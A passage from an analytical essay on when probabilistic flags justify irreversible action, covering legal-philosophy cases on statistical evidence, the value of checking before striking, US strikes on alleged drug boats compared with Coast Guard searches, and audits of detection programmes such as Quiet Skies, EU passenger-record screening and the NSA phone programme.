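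Many philosophers and lawyers think that some kinds of evidence cannot justify punishing a person, however high the probability of guilt. They rely on imaginary cases. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, describes one by the law professor Charles Nesson, in which 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard murder a guard together while the other hides in a shed. Nobody can tell which prisoner hid, so each is 96% likely to be guilty. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, discuss a case in which only ten of the 1,000 spectators in a stadium bought tickets, so a spectator called John is 99% likely to be a gatecrasher.

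The argument from these cases to flags runs as follows:

1. The numbers make it very likely that each prisoner is a murderer and that John is a gatecrasher.
2. It would still be wrong to punish any of them on the numbers alone.
3. It would be acceptable to punish them on the word of a witness, or on a video, that made their guilt no more probable.
4. Punishment therefore requires something besides a high probability.
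5. Statistics about a group do not provide it.
6. Killing someone needs at least as good a justification as punishing him, so statistics about a group cannot justify that either.

It is hard to say what statistical evidence lacks. Thomson thinks it lacks a causal connection to the crime. In her example, a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road, and Red Cab owns six of the ten taxis in town that night. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why he thinks so. Red Cab's share of the taxis neither explains the accident nor results from it. A jury that relied on the share alone would be right only by luck, and Thomson thinks it is unjust to hold someone liable on that basis.

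Enoch and colleagues appeal instead to sensitivity. A verdict is sensitive if it would have been different had the facts been different. If John had bought a ticket, the attendance figures would have been the same, so the court would still have convicted him. A video, however, would probably have shown him paying.

Either test rules out some signatures and not others. A man between 20 and 40 in a militant district would be that age and live there whether or not he was a militant, so the description is like the attendance figures. A courier makes overnight trips to deliver messages and would probably travel less if he gave up the work, so a flag based on those trips is at least partly evidence about him. But the same flag fails the sensitivity test for a reporter like Zaidan, whose work would have taken him to the same places anyway.

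Another of Thomson's examples resembles most flags more closely. A witness sees a one-legged, left-handed, bald and very tall man commit a murder, and a defendant called Mullins fits the description. Only 1 man in 10 million fits it, but in a world of a billion men that leaves 100 suspects, so the chance that Mullins did it is 1%. Evidence against Mullins himself would have to depend on something that distinguishes him from the other 99. An analyst with thousands of flagged phones likewise needs something that distinguishes one phone from the rest.

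### The reply that all evidence is statistical

Critics of the argument reject the second step because they see no real difference between such statistics and a witness's testimony. Enoch and colleagues describe a witness who identifies a company's buses correctly 70% of the time. Of 100 buses she attributes to the company, about 30 belong to someone else. It is hard to see why a court should trust her but ignore the company's 70% share of the buses in the area. Shaviro suggests that people may be reluctant to convict the prisoners partly because the evidence is so starkly numerical.

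Thomson accepts that our confidence in a witness may ultimately rest on statistics. But she argues that the jury can use these statistics to judge how likely it is that the taxi's colour caused the testimony, while the company's share of the taxis suggests no such cause. Schmalbeck, in *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, found her main argument unconvincing, though he was "far from sure" that she was wrong. Krauss (2022), in *Statistical Evidence*, also argues that statistics can be enough. They are in a minority. Most scholars have tried to explain why courts are right to refuse to rely on statistics alone, according to *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*.

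Enoch and colleagues give the best reason for not letting sensitivity override accuracy. They ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their children. One convicts only on evidence that gives knowledge of guilt, and the other relies on less respectable evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose the second, and regard choosing the first as a fetish. A civilian in a war zone would presumably also prefer the army that attacks fewer innocent people, even if its evidence were less respectable.

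They still think courts should be wary of statistics, because convicting people on statistics weakens their incentive to obey the law. If the court will convict John whether or not he buys a ticket, the threat of punishment gives him no reason to buy one. The same applies to a strike based on group membership. If an army kills men for living in a certain district, a man there gains no safety by refusing to join the militants.

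A strike is also meant to prevent an attack rather than punish one, and prevention often relies on statistics. Doctors, for example, treat patients based on trials with other people. But those patients can usually refuse treatment, and they stand to benefit from it. A man whom an army kills because of a group statistic can neither refuse nor benefit, so the comparison with medicine supports the way the threshold is calculated better than it supports killing him.

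For rare targets, the dispute seldom affects the decision, because the flags are too unreliable to pass a strict threshold anyway. It matters more for a list like Lavender's. If 90% of the men on the list are militants and an officer knows nothing else about one of them, that man is in much the same position as one of Nesson's prisoners. Even an officer who sides with the critics should want evidence that distinguishes the man from the others on the list, because such evidence also helps find the one in ten who is innocent.

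### When a missed attack would be catastrophic

Thomson's own account allows a lower standard when the danger is great. She requires more certainty the more the loss from wrongly relying on a belief exceeds the loss from failing to act on it when it is true. Security officials can reply that the loss from failing to act may be enormous. After the September 2001 attacks, according to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney argued that the government had to respond to even a 1% chance of terrorists obtaining a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty.

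The threshold formula seems to support acting. If an attack would kill 100,000 people and killing the attacker would prevent it, the threshold is about 1 in 100,000. In the imaginary country, a person flagged as an associate had a 1 in 2,000 chance of being an attacker, which is 50 times the threshold.

But this assumes that every attacker could kill 100,000 people. Suppose only 1 attacker in 1,000 has the means to do so and the others would kill ten people each. Stopping an attacker would then save about 110 lives on average, and the threshold would be 0.9%, about 18 times the chance that a flagged person is an attacker. For the killings to break even, about 1 attacker in 50 would need the means to kill 100,000 people. With 55 attackers a year, the country would have to expect about one such attack every year. Anyone who justifies a low threshold by the size of a possible attack should therefore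 also say how often such attacks would happen.

The risk of a catastrophic attack does support mild measures. Even if each attacker would kill only ten people, a 1 in 2,000 chance that someone is an attacker may be ample reason to question them for a few minutes, because questioning does so little harm. Airports search everyone's luggage for similar reasons.

The case for acting is also stronger when intelligence points to a particular attack. Shortly before the Kabul strike of August 2021, a bomb at the airport killed more than 100 people. Suppose commanders expected another bomb to kill 100 people, and expected the strike to kill the driver and nine bystanders, as it did. The threshold would be 10 ÷ 101, or about 10%. In the earlier hypothetical calculation, the driver's behaviour could support at most a 17% chance that the car carried a bomb, which would have been enough. This assumes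 that only a missile could have stopped the car before it reached the airport.

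## Irreversible action compared with waiting or a reversible check

The threshold formula compares acting with doing nothing, but officials can often watch for longer or check first. When more information is coming, an irreversible action such as killing needs a higher probability than the formula gives.

### What waiting is worth

Two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, explained why it can be worth delaying an irreversible action. A government that preserves a wild forest can still fell it later, but it cannot undo the felling. If the government expects to learn more about what the forest is worth, preserving it for now has an extra benefit, called option value, because the government can use what it learns. This benefit exists even if the government does not mind taking risks.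 It disappears if officials will learn nothing new, or if nothing they could learn would change their decision.

Suppose officials can either strike a flagged person now or first make a check that always shows whether he is a target. As before, *p* is the probability that the flag is right, B is the benefit of acting on a real target, and H is the harm of acting on an innocent person. Striking now is worth, on average,

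*p* × B − (1 − *p*) × H

If officials check first, they never strike an innocent person, but a real target has a chance *e* of escaping in the meantime. Checking first is worth

*p* × (1 − *e*) × B

Subtracting the value of striking now from the value of checking first shows that waiting is better when

(1 − *p*) × H > *p* × *e* × B

The left side is the harm to innocent people that the check prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost when targets escape. If *p* is 0.8 and H equals B, waiting is better whenever *e* is below 25%. Of 100 flagged people, 20 are innocent, and the check spares all of them. The lost benefit exceeds the prevented harm only if more than 20 of the 80 real targets escape.

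By the same inequality, *p* must be above H ÷ (H + *e* × B) for acting at once to be better than checking.

| Chance that a target escapes during the check | Threshold for acting at once if B equals H | Threshold if B is ten times H |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | 67% | 17% |
| 25% | 80% | 29% |
| 10% | 91% | 50% |
| 1% | 99% | 91% |

The top row matches the ordinary formula, because a check that every target escapes is no better than doing nothing. The right-hand column applies to a man who would kill ten people. Officials could justify killing him on a 9% probability if they could not check first, but they would need 50% if they could check and only one such man in ten would escape.

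Real checks are imperfect, and wrongly clearing a target has the same effect as an escape. Suppose that 10% of targets escape, and the check wrongly clears 10% of the remaining targets and wrongly confirms 10% of the innocent people. Among the 100 flagged people, checking would still spare 18 innocent people and lose about 15 targets. The loss from an escape may also be smaller than B, since investigators can sometimes find the same person again the following week.

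### Strikes and searches on the same routes

Since September 2025, the US military has been destroying boats that it says were carrying drugs through the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. A strike on 30 November 2026 killed six people and was the 73rd the military had disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Another on 5 December killed two, bringing the death toll to at least 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). The Pentagon had announced the end of the campaign in August, according to *Kaine Statement on Latest Reporting on U.S. Strikes Targeting Random Fishing Boats* (2026), issued by Senator Kaine, a Democrat who opposes the strikes.

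The US Coast Guard stops and searches suspected boats on the same routes, so it learns what was on board. A strike usually makes that impossible. *Coast Guard Did NOT Report 21% Of Suspected Trafficking Boats* (Malashenko, 2025) reproduces a Coast Guard letter with the results from 1 September 2024 to 7 October 2025.

| Where the Coast Guard stopped the boats | Boats stopped | No contraband on board | No contraband and no apparent federal crime |
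|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 212 | 41 (19%) | 24 (11%) |
| Caribbean | 69 | 14 (20%) | 11 (16%) |
| Off Venezuela (included in the Caribbean figures) | 14 | 3 (21%) | 2 (14%) |

The Coast Guard used no lethal force against any of the 212 boats. On 105 occasions it used other force to warn or disable a boat that would not stop.

About four in five of the boats off Venezuela had drugs, though some social media posts reversed the figures and claimed that only 21% did. A PPV of about 80% is far higher than the 1% to 10% that the NSA's courier detector might have achieved. The boats are therefore more useful for examining irreversible action than for examining rare-event prediction. Even if flags are usually right, killing people because of them may be worse than checking first.

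In fiscal year 2024, the Coast Guard disrupted drug smuggling in 91 of 125 interdictions and found no drugs in the other 27%, according to *Is Rand Paul right that a quarter of Coast Guard searches* (Putterman, 2025). In 2021, the share without drugs was 41%. These figures are not exact error rates because a crew may throw its cocaine overboard before the Coast Guard arrives, and the agency has not explained how it counts such cases.

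If the 19% rate applied to the strikes, about 48 of the 248 dead would have been on boats without contraband. About 28 would have been on boats with no sign of any federal crime.

### Would the smugglers have escaped?

Nobody has published the chance that a smuggling boat escapes once a military aircraft is following it. The Coast Guard is short of ships. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2026), a report by the audit office of Congress, found that the service missed its target for removing cocaine every year from 2015 to 2024. In 2023 it supplied only half of the cutters requested by the task force that finds smugglers at sea. But the cocaine target covers all the cocaine known to be moving on smuggling boats, including any that no ship was near enough to chase, so the missed targets don't show how often boats escape once an aircraft is following them.

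When a cutter is close, even several boats may not get away. CBS News' *Coast Guard intercepts "triple threat" of boats holding 3 tons of cocaine* (2026) reports that one cutter's crew stopped three boats at once off Colombia in May 2026. A marksman in a helicopter fired at the engines of the boat that refused to stop, and the Coast Guard rescued the men who jumped overboard. The three boats held 6,085 pounds of cocaine.

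The chance of escape also depends on where the government sends its ships. The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), a report to Congress, reports an average of five Coast Guard cutters a day in the area in August and September 2025, but only about two from April to June 2026. In those three months, the military spent about $174 million on the strike campaign, struck at least 19 boats and killed an estimated 56 people. The Coast Guard stopped 25 boats, seized nearly 21 tons of cocaine and detained 45 people.

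An American strike on a boat on 2 September 2025 left two men clinging to part of the hull. They drifted for about 45 minutes while American officers watched, according to The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026). A person familiar with the briefings said that the officers were under no time pressure and that no other vessels were nearby. Admiral Frank Bradley, the commander, then ordered another strike, which killed both men. According to a lawmaker, a military lawyer had advised that this strike was lawful, and an official said Bradley did not regard the men's waving as surrender. Regardless of whether the strike was lawful, the men had almost no chance of escape, so even a small doubt about who they were made waiting the better choice.

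### What a strike gains over a search

Boarding a boat lets a crew check for drugs and seize any it finds, which achieves the main purpose of a strike without killing anyone. Suppose that three people are on each boat, 80% of the boats carry drugs, and half would escape if the military waited for a ship. If all deaths count equally, striking at once is better only if stopping a loaded boat saves more than 7.5 lives. That threshold falls to 1.5 if the smugglers' deaths count for nothing.

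President Trump has said that each strike saves 25,000 American lives. Briceño (2026) pointed out in *What to know about US military boat strikes* that, at that rate, five strikes would save about twice as many people as die of overdoses in the United States in a year. The administration has not said what kind of drugs the boats carried, or how much. Experts cited by the Lead Inspector General say traffickers absorb the occasional loss of a small boat, which suggests that stopping one shipment saves far fewer than 25,000 lives.

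The government's treatment of captured crews is also hard to reconcile with a large benefit from killing them. Hill's *Even as U.S. Blows Up Boats, Coast Guard Captures Others at Sea* quotes a New York Times report that the authorities were sending home most of the people caught on these routes. If a smuggler is harmless enough to release, nearly all the benefit of a strike must come from destroying the cargo or deterring other smugglers.

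Deterrence is the best argument for a strike over a search, because a search may frighten smugglers less. After a year, officials claimed that illicit activity at sea had fallen by 65% in the western Caribbean and 60% in the eastern Caribbean (Hill, 2026, *Officials Provide Update on Operation Southern Spear 1 Year After Its Launch*). Early evidence suggested otherwise, as *U.S. Coast Guard Sees No Drop in Cocaine Boat Traffic* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) reported that one cutter alone had intercepted 15 boats since the strikes began. Boat traffic may have fallen since, but the watchdog report notes that traffickers have moved cocaine to land routes and container ships. A fall in boat traffic therefore does not show how much less cocaine reaches the United States.

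### The reply that strikes rest on better intelligence

Defenders of the strikes can object that the Coast Guard's error rate does not apply to strikes. The drug policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins told Putterman that the people who decide on a strike "may demand a much higher certainty rate before shooting". Secretary of State Marco Rubio has testified that officers sometimes call off strikes because of doubt and that a legal officer reviews each strike. Most of the officials who spoke to The Intercept believed the boats were involved in some kind of smuggling.

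Better intelligence would strengthen the case for striking at once. If H equals B and 95% of the targeted boats are smuggling, waiting is better only if fewer than about 5% would escape. If 99% are smuggling, that limit falls to about 1%. Even so, if 5% of the boats were not smuggling and carried as many people as the others, about 12 of the 248 dead would have been on them.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the intelligence is that good. PBS's *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America* reported that the military had given no evidence that any of the boats carried drugs, and had repeatedly cited intelligence that they were on known trafficking routes. Blackburn's *They are murder victims* reported that officials told the inspector general they could not publicly disclose what determines whether the military destroys a boat or the Coast Guard intercepts it.

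Kaine (2026) wrote to Trump that the classified notices Congress receives after each strike suggest the military has killed people who were not involved in drug trafficking. A White House spokeswoman replied that every strike had hit "designated narcoterrorists", but did not address what Kaine said was in the notices. Kaine is a committed opponent, and nobody outside the government can check his reading, but he has read the notices himself.

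The Coast Guard could settle much of this by boarding a random sample of boats that meet the strike criteria. If it boarded 60 and found drugs on all of them, the share without drugs would be no more than about 5% by the rule of three. At its spring 2026 pace, the Coast Guard would take about seven months to stop 60 boats.

### Drugs on a boat and the people on it

Searching a boat's cargo does not establish what each person was doing aboard. The boat that was struck on 2 September 2025 carried 11 people, although such boats usually have a crew of two or three. When asked at a classified briefing whether any of them could have been victims of human trafficking, Rear Admiral Brian Bennett answered, "They could be," according to two people present. Special Operations Command said it knew of no such allegation.

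Bradley reportedly told lawmakers that intelligence officials had verified the identities of all 11. According to Good Morning America, officials linked each of them to the drug trade but were unclear about how deeply each was involved. Senator Mark Warner contrasted a "narco-terrorist" with a fisherman who earns $100 for an occasional trip. In later briefings, officials called one of the 11 a member of a designated terrorist organisation and the other ten "affiliates". Two officials who heard this told The Intercept that someone might count as an affiliate after little more than a conversation with a member.

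Official accounts of the criteria also differ. General Francis Donovan, who leads the US command for the region, testified that the military considers both what the people are doing and whether they belong to a designated group. Representative Sara Jacobs said that Pentagon officials told her they did not need to identify the individuals, only to show a connection to such a group or an affiliate. Kaine said that having drugs on board is not one of the criteria.

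The PPV depends on whether it counts boats or people. Suppose 80% of the boats hit by missiles are smuggling drugs, and a quarter of the people on the smuggling boats are passengers with no part in it. If every boat carries the same number of people, only 60% of the people killed are smugglers. A missile kills everyone on board, whereas an officer who boards the boat can question the passengers and let them go.

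### Why errors disappear after a strike

The label given to a person rarely changes after the military kills them, because the cargo sinks and almost nobody survives to give another account. The Coast Guard searched for survivors after ten of the strikes and found one living person and two bodies. Officials also have no reason to investigate further if they describe everyone they kill as a narco-terrorist.

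Officials told Turse (*Total Whitewash*, 2026) that the Pentagon's report on civilian deaths in 2025 counted none from the boat strikes. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) also says that the count excluded those deaths. A count of zero is almost no evidence that the strikes were accurate, because one would expect it whether every strike had hit the right people or nobody could find the mistakes.

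Suppose two agencies each pick out 100 boats, and 81 in each group carry drugs. One agency boards its boats, finds the 19 mistakes, and can look for what those boats had in common. The other destroys its boats and records 100 successes. If it then uses those records to train analysts or software, it will flag more boats like the 19 innocent ones. Its recorded PPV will stay at 100% no matter how many innocent boats it destroys.

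The Pentagon's inspector general is reviewing whether the military followed its six-step targeting process in these strikes. The review could find skipped steps or poor records. But officers can follow the process correctly and still choose the wrong boat, so investigators cannot measure how often this happened unless they also find out who and what was on board.

### Planning the follow-up before the search

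Doctors have criteria for deciding whether to screen for a disease when a positive result is not enough to justify treatment. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968), which Wilson and Jungner wrote for the World Health Organization, lists ten. A suitable test is only one of them. Others include an accepted treatment for people found to have the disease, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. Without these, a screening programme would give people alarming results that doctors could not confirm or act on.

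Officials running a programme that flags people should likewise decide before the first search who will check each flag, how they will check it, and what each result will allow officials to do. The number of flags should also match the number of checks the agency can make. The search for drug boats did not meet this standard even before the strikes, because the task force could find more boats than the Coast Guard had ships to stop. A government in that position can add ships, limit its search to the boats it can reach, or let some go.

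The comparison with medicine is limited because a person, unlike a tumour, may try to escape while investigators wait for a second test. This risk is a reason to station investigators nearby in advance, but it does not make the first test more accurate.

### When waiting is wrong

Waiting is the wrong choice when *p* × *e* × B is greater than (1 − *p*) × H. If there is an 80% chance that a man is about to kill ten people, and killing an innocent man counts as one life lost, officials should wait only if the chance that he attacks first is below 2.5%. There is no time for a check if he has already begun shooting.

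Waiting is also wrong if it brings no useful information. Officials who watch a suspect for another week without deciding what would clear him give a real attacker more time and may learn nothing. Some checks are too dangerous, such as sending a guard to open the boot of a car that probably contains a bomb. The risk to the guard should then be added to the loss from escapes in the inequality.

In the Kabul example, there was at most a 17% chance that the car carried a bomb, the bomb would have killed 100 people, and the strike killed ten. If a check could have shown whether there was a bomb, waiting would have been better as long as the chance of the bomb going off before the check was finished was below about 54%. That chance might have been higher than 54% for a car at the airport gate, but it was probably lower for a car parked in a courtyard three kilometres away, provided that soldiers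 could have stopped it on the road.

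## What detection programmes have found when their flags were followed up

Officials who check flags before acting on them can learn how often the flags were right. The Coast Guard checks whenever it boards a suspected boat, and finds contraband on about four in five. Programmes that search whole populations rarely keep such good records, but auditors, courts, journalists and leaked documents have revealed some of what happened after six of these programmes raised flags.

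Two of the six programmes involve screening air passengers. In the United States, Quiet Skies looked for suspicious travel patterns until 2025. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) examined its rules, and Techdirt's *TSA Oversight Says Agency's Suspicionless Surveillance Program Is Worthless* quotes TSA's defence of them. In the European Union, police units search airlines' booking records, and *Passenger data at German police* (2021) gives results for Germany.

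The other four are the Border Patrol's licence plate readers, the German police search for "sleepers" after September 2001, the NSA's collection of American phone records, and a Chinese police system in Xinjiang. Tau and Burke investigated the plate readers for the Associated Press, and the National Research Council described the German search. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the NSA's collection in 2014. The Xinjiang system's results appear in documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019.

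| Programme | People screened | People flagged | Flags confirmed | Action taken | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet Skies | Passengers flying to the US | GAO gave no total; marshals followed about 5,000 people in under four months of 2018 | 58 later put on the terrorist watchlist | Extra searches, air marshals on flights | GAO; Techdirt |
| EU passenger records | Everyone flying into or out of the EU | 111,588 matches in Germany in 2019 | 1,960 left after human review | Police or customs checks | *Passenger data at German police* |
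| Border Patrol plate readers | Millions of drivers | No published figure | No published figure | Traffic stops, searches, arrests | Associated Press |
| German profile search | Millions of residents | About 32,000, cut to 1,689 | No sleepers | Police investigation | National Research Council |
| NSA phone records | Nearly everyone with an American phone | No public total | 1 previously unknown suspect in seven years | FBI investigation | Oversight board |
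| Xinjiang platform | Residents of Xinjiang | 24,412 in one week of June 2017 | No known check | 15,683 sent to camps, 706 criminally detained | Leaked police documents |

"Confirmed" means something different in nearly every row. A watchlisted traveller may be innocent, and a German match that passed review was only judged to merit police attention.

### Quiet Skies

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, began writing travel-pattern rules after the attempted underwear bombing of December 2009. The bomber had not been on the terrorist watchlist, and TSA wanted to find others like him. A rule might pick out passengers in a certain age range on flights from a certain country. Anyone who matched got a pat-down and a closer search on the way to the United States. Passengers who matched a smaller set, the Quiet Skies rules, were also searched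 this way on later flights for a limited time. From March 2018, air marshals followed these passengers on board as well. The Los Angeles Times' *TSA program kept surveilling some travelers without reason, audit finds* (2020) reports that the marshals noted whether they fidgeted, sweated or stared.

When GAO asked how well the rules worked, TSA had tried only one test, a count of Quiet Skies passengers who were later added to the watchlist. The count left out 93% of the rules, and TSA officials admitted that the result was hard to interpret without the same rate for other passengers. The marshals filed a report after every flight, even when they had nothing to report, but the office that wrote the rules did not regularly review these reports.

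A year later, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) concluded that TSA had set no performance goals or measures that could show whether the programme worked. The Points Guy's *TSA Quiet Skies under fire* reports that the inspector general found that Quiet Skies led TSA to deny travel to just one passenger in fiscal years 2015 to 2019.

The homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, closed the Quiet Skies programme on 5 June 2025. She said it had cost about $200 million a year without stopping a single attack (The Washington Times, 2025). A senator said at the hearing *Examining the Weaponization of the Quiet Skies Program* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2026) that marshals had covered more than 180,000 flights since 2018. If the whole budget went on those flights, each cost about $8,000. The journalist Matt Taibbi testified that the programme had never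 led to an arrest.

Noem also accused the Biden administration of using Quiet Skies against its opponents. Representative Bennie Thompson called this a lie (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics*, 2025). The main example was Tulsi Gabbard, a former congresswoman whom air marshals followed in 2024. A lawyer for the marshals who exposed this testified that TSA had added her to the programme the day after she criticised Kamala Harris in a television interview. But the Democrats on the Senate committee (HSGAC Minority, 2025) cited written answers from TSA under President Trump, which said that she first matched a rule two days before the interview and that no official had influenced the match. Someone on the watchlist had booked her flight, and his contact details were in her reservation.

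The documents support the Democrats' account, but that account does not reflect well on the rule. The software applied the rule correctly, and armed officers still followed a politician because of who had booked her ticket. TSA then cleared her automatically. Under this rule, people left the list after three encounters or 20 days, whichever came first, without anyone having to decide whether they were dangerous. TSA could therefore clear thousands of people without learning how many of its flags had been wrong.

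### What 58 watchlisted travellers show

TSA told the inspector general that it had reviewed Quiet Skies encounters between 2014 and 2019 and found that 58 of the people flagged were now in the government's database of known or suspected terrorists. In the letter, which Techdirt quotes, TSA wrote that this made flagged passengers about 30 times "more likely to pose an actual high risk" than a random passenger. The Los Angeles Times described the database as the no-fly list, which is only one part of it.

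A factor of 30 is a lift, so the PPV is 30 times the base rate. Half of the flagged passengers would end up on the watchlist only if 1 in 60 random passengers did. If the rate among random passengers were 1 in 10,000, the PPV would be 0.3%.

TSA did not say how many people it had flagged, but the number was at least about 5,000. Officials told Congress in 2018 that marshals had followed about that many US citizens since March and found none of them suspicious. Even if TSA had flagged nobody else in six years, the PPV would be 58 out of 5,000, or 1.2%. If marshals continued at the same pace until the end of 2019, they would have followed about 27,500 people, and the PPV would be about 0.2%, or 1 in 470. Anyone flagged before March 2018 would lower it further.

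Chance cannot explain the lift. If the rate for random passengers is accurate, the 95% interval for 58 cases gives a lift of about 23 to 39. But flags and watchlist entries may have the same causes. Gabbard matched a rule that flags people with links to someone already on the watchlist, and such links are also a common reason for adding someone to it. Some of the 58 may also have been added because TSA flagged them and marshals then reported on them.

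Being on the watchlist does not prove that someone is a terrorist, because people can be listed without being convicted or even arrested. Mark Crowder, an air marshal, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that in 2021 he found his wife listed as a domestic terrorist for entering the Capitol on 6 January. He said she had attended a rally and gone back to her hotel. Marshals followed her on about 13 flights over almost two years. She was not in Quiet Skies, but if she had been, TSA could have counted her as a success for the programme.

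### European passenger records

European law requires airlines to send their booking records to a police unit in each member state. The units compare the records with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", which are patterns meant to find criminals the police do not yet know. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected at least five of every six people the software had flagged, according to figures in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020). The EU's highest court later cited these figures.

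The German figures are worse. In 2019 reviewers went through 111,588 matches, about 300 a day, and judged 1,960 worth passing on, or about 1 in 57.

These numbers are weaker evidence against pattern searches than they appear. *Passenger data at German police* reports that many German matches arose because two people had similar names and the airline had not recorded a date of birth. A passport check can quickly correct these identity errors. The five-in-six figure also combines database matches with pattern matches, so we cannot tell from it how often the patterns alone were wrong.

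The successes are equally hard to attribute. In 2024 Germany processed records on 153.7 million passengers, up from 125.7 million the year before, and heise online's *BKA* puts the number of arrests at 1,525, or about one per 100,000 passengers. But the German unit checks passengers against wanted notices as well as patterns, as the German Federal Government's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) explains, and the arrest total does not separate the two. Arrests of people the police already wanted are no evidence that the unit can identify unknown suspects by how they travel.

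According to eucrim, the European Commission defended the system by arguing that it identified high-risk travellers without troubling honest ones, because only a small fraction of passengers' data reached the police. The small fraction means that few people were inconvenienced, but it doesn't show how many of them were guilty or how many criminals flew without triggering a match.

### How many errors are too many?

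A Belgian civil rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the law, but the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the system in June 2022. The judges acknowledged the "fairly substantial" number of false positives, but held that these did not make the system unsuitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime, because software had already identified some dangerous passengers. They wrote that the system's suitability depended mainly on people checking the results properly.

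The court therefore set rules for that check. A person must review every match using clear and objective criteria, and may pass it to the police only if there is reasonable suspicion. The unit must document the review. If the reviewer disagrees with the software's result, the police must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion. They may not base a decision that significantly affects someone solely on the software's result. The criteria must include facts that count in a passenger's favour as well as against, and the unit must revise them regularly to reduce false positives.

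The judges also prohibited self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weights of those criteria, without human review. One reason was that people cannot effectively challenge a result in court if nobody can explain why the program flagged them. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), from the digital rights network EDRi, interprets this as a ban on machine learning. The legal scholars Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula call the ban's scope debatable in Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023). A random forest like the one in SKYNET does not change after training, so the literal wording might allow it. But few reviewers could explain why hundreds of decision trees had flagged a passenger, so the judges' objection to opacity would apply equally to it.

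The court did not decide what error rate would be too high. Thönnes and Vavoula note that the base rate problem came up at the hearing but that the court did not address it in its judgment. EDRi complains that if an error rate above 80% is acceptable, there is no real limit.

I would put the limit at a different point from EDRi.

A match by itself only leads an official to look at a booking, so it is tolerable for five in six matches to be wrong. Positive mammograms are wrong more often than that. The error rate matters most among passengers whom the police then stop, search or arrest. The court required reasonable suspicion at that stage, but it did not require anyone to measure how often that suspicion was right.

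### Plate readers without a hit rate

Nobody outside the Border Patrol can estimate, even roughly, how often its flags on drivers are right. Tau and Burke described drivers whom police stopped but did not charge, among them Alek Schott, whose overnight business trip ended in a roadside search that found nothing. Cases like his prove that the Border Patrol's software flags innocent people, as any such software would. They don't establish how often it does so, because reporters hear mainly from people with a grievance, and a list of drug seizures would be just as one-sided.

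Even the agency may find it hard to calculate a hit rate, because the real reason for these stops is kept secret. When a local officer uses a traffic offence to hide a federal tip, the police file may record a speeding stop without mentioning the flag. If the search finds nothing, the mistake is then lost among thousands of ordinary stops.

The agency would also have to decide what counts as a hit. Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo's stop led to an arrest and the seizure of a trailer, but no charges, so that flag would be a success if the agency counted arrests and a failure if it counted contraband or convictions.

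Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent body, uses rules to pick out international travellers for inspection. Officials told GAO that an analyst reviews the inspection results every day to see whether the rules are finding the right people. The Border Patrol could do the same with cars if it recorded every flag, including those that led to no stop, along with what officers found.

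### Germany's search for sleepers

The German police investigated the 1,689 men they had flagged and found no sleepers. Assuming the investigators would have recognised a sleeper, the PPV was at most about 0.2% by the rule of three. A sleeper who lived quietly enough might have escaped notice, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.

A Moroccan student in North Rhine-Westphalia, where the police had collected data on about 5.2 million people, challenged the search in the Federal Constitutional Court. In April 2006 the court ruled that the police may run such a search only when there is a concrete danger to something as important as life or the security of the state. The general threat of terrorism since September 2001 was not enough. The judges took into account that the search covered huge numbers of people who had given no cause for suspicion, and that it could stigmatise Muslims.

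The ruling forbids profile searches when the police have no specific lead, which is when they are most attractive but also when the base rate is lowest. Evidence of a particular plot in a particular city would legally justify the search and allow the police to search a much smaller group.

### The NSA's phone records

In the NSA's phone programme, analysts started from a number they had already linked to terrorism and followed its calls to other numbers, the method that critics of pattern searches prefer. To trace these calls, the agency collected the call records of nearly everyone in the United States.

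The oversight board read the classified files on the cases that officials considered the programme's successes. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of the investigation. In one case in seven years, the records arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali armed group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him without the programme.

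The board therefore asked whether correct flags gave investigators information they could not have obtained otherwise. Many of the numbers the NSA passed on may have belonged to terrorists' contacts, but the FBI could often get the same information with an ordinary court order. A programme can have a high PPV and still add nothing if investigators already know the people it correctly flags.

Officials replied that finding nothing is also useful, because it can reassure them that a foreign plot has no American accomplices. That is true only if the search would probably have found any accomplices, and the public evidence does not establish that it would.

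Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those linked to a suspect. According to the board's 2020 report, this smaller programme cost $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports, two of which contained information that the FBI did not already have. One of the two led to a new investigation. The other led the FBI to check a person, after which it took no further action. The NSA had shut the programme down by the time the board reported.

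### Flags as grounds for detention in Xinjiang

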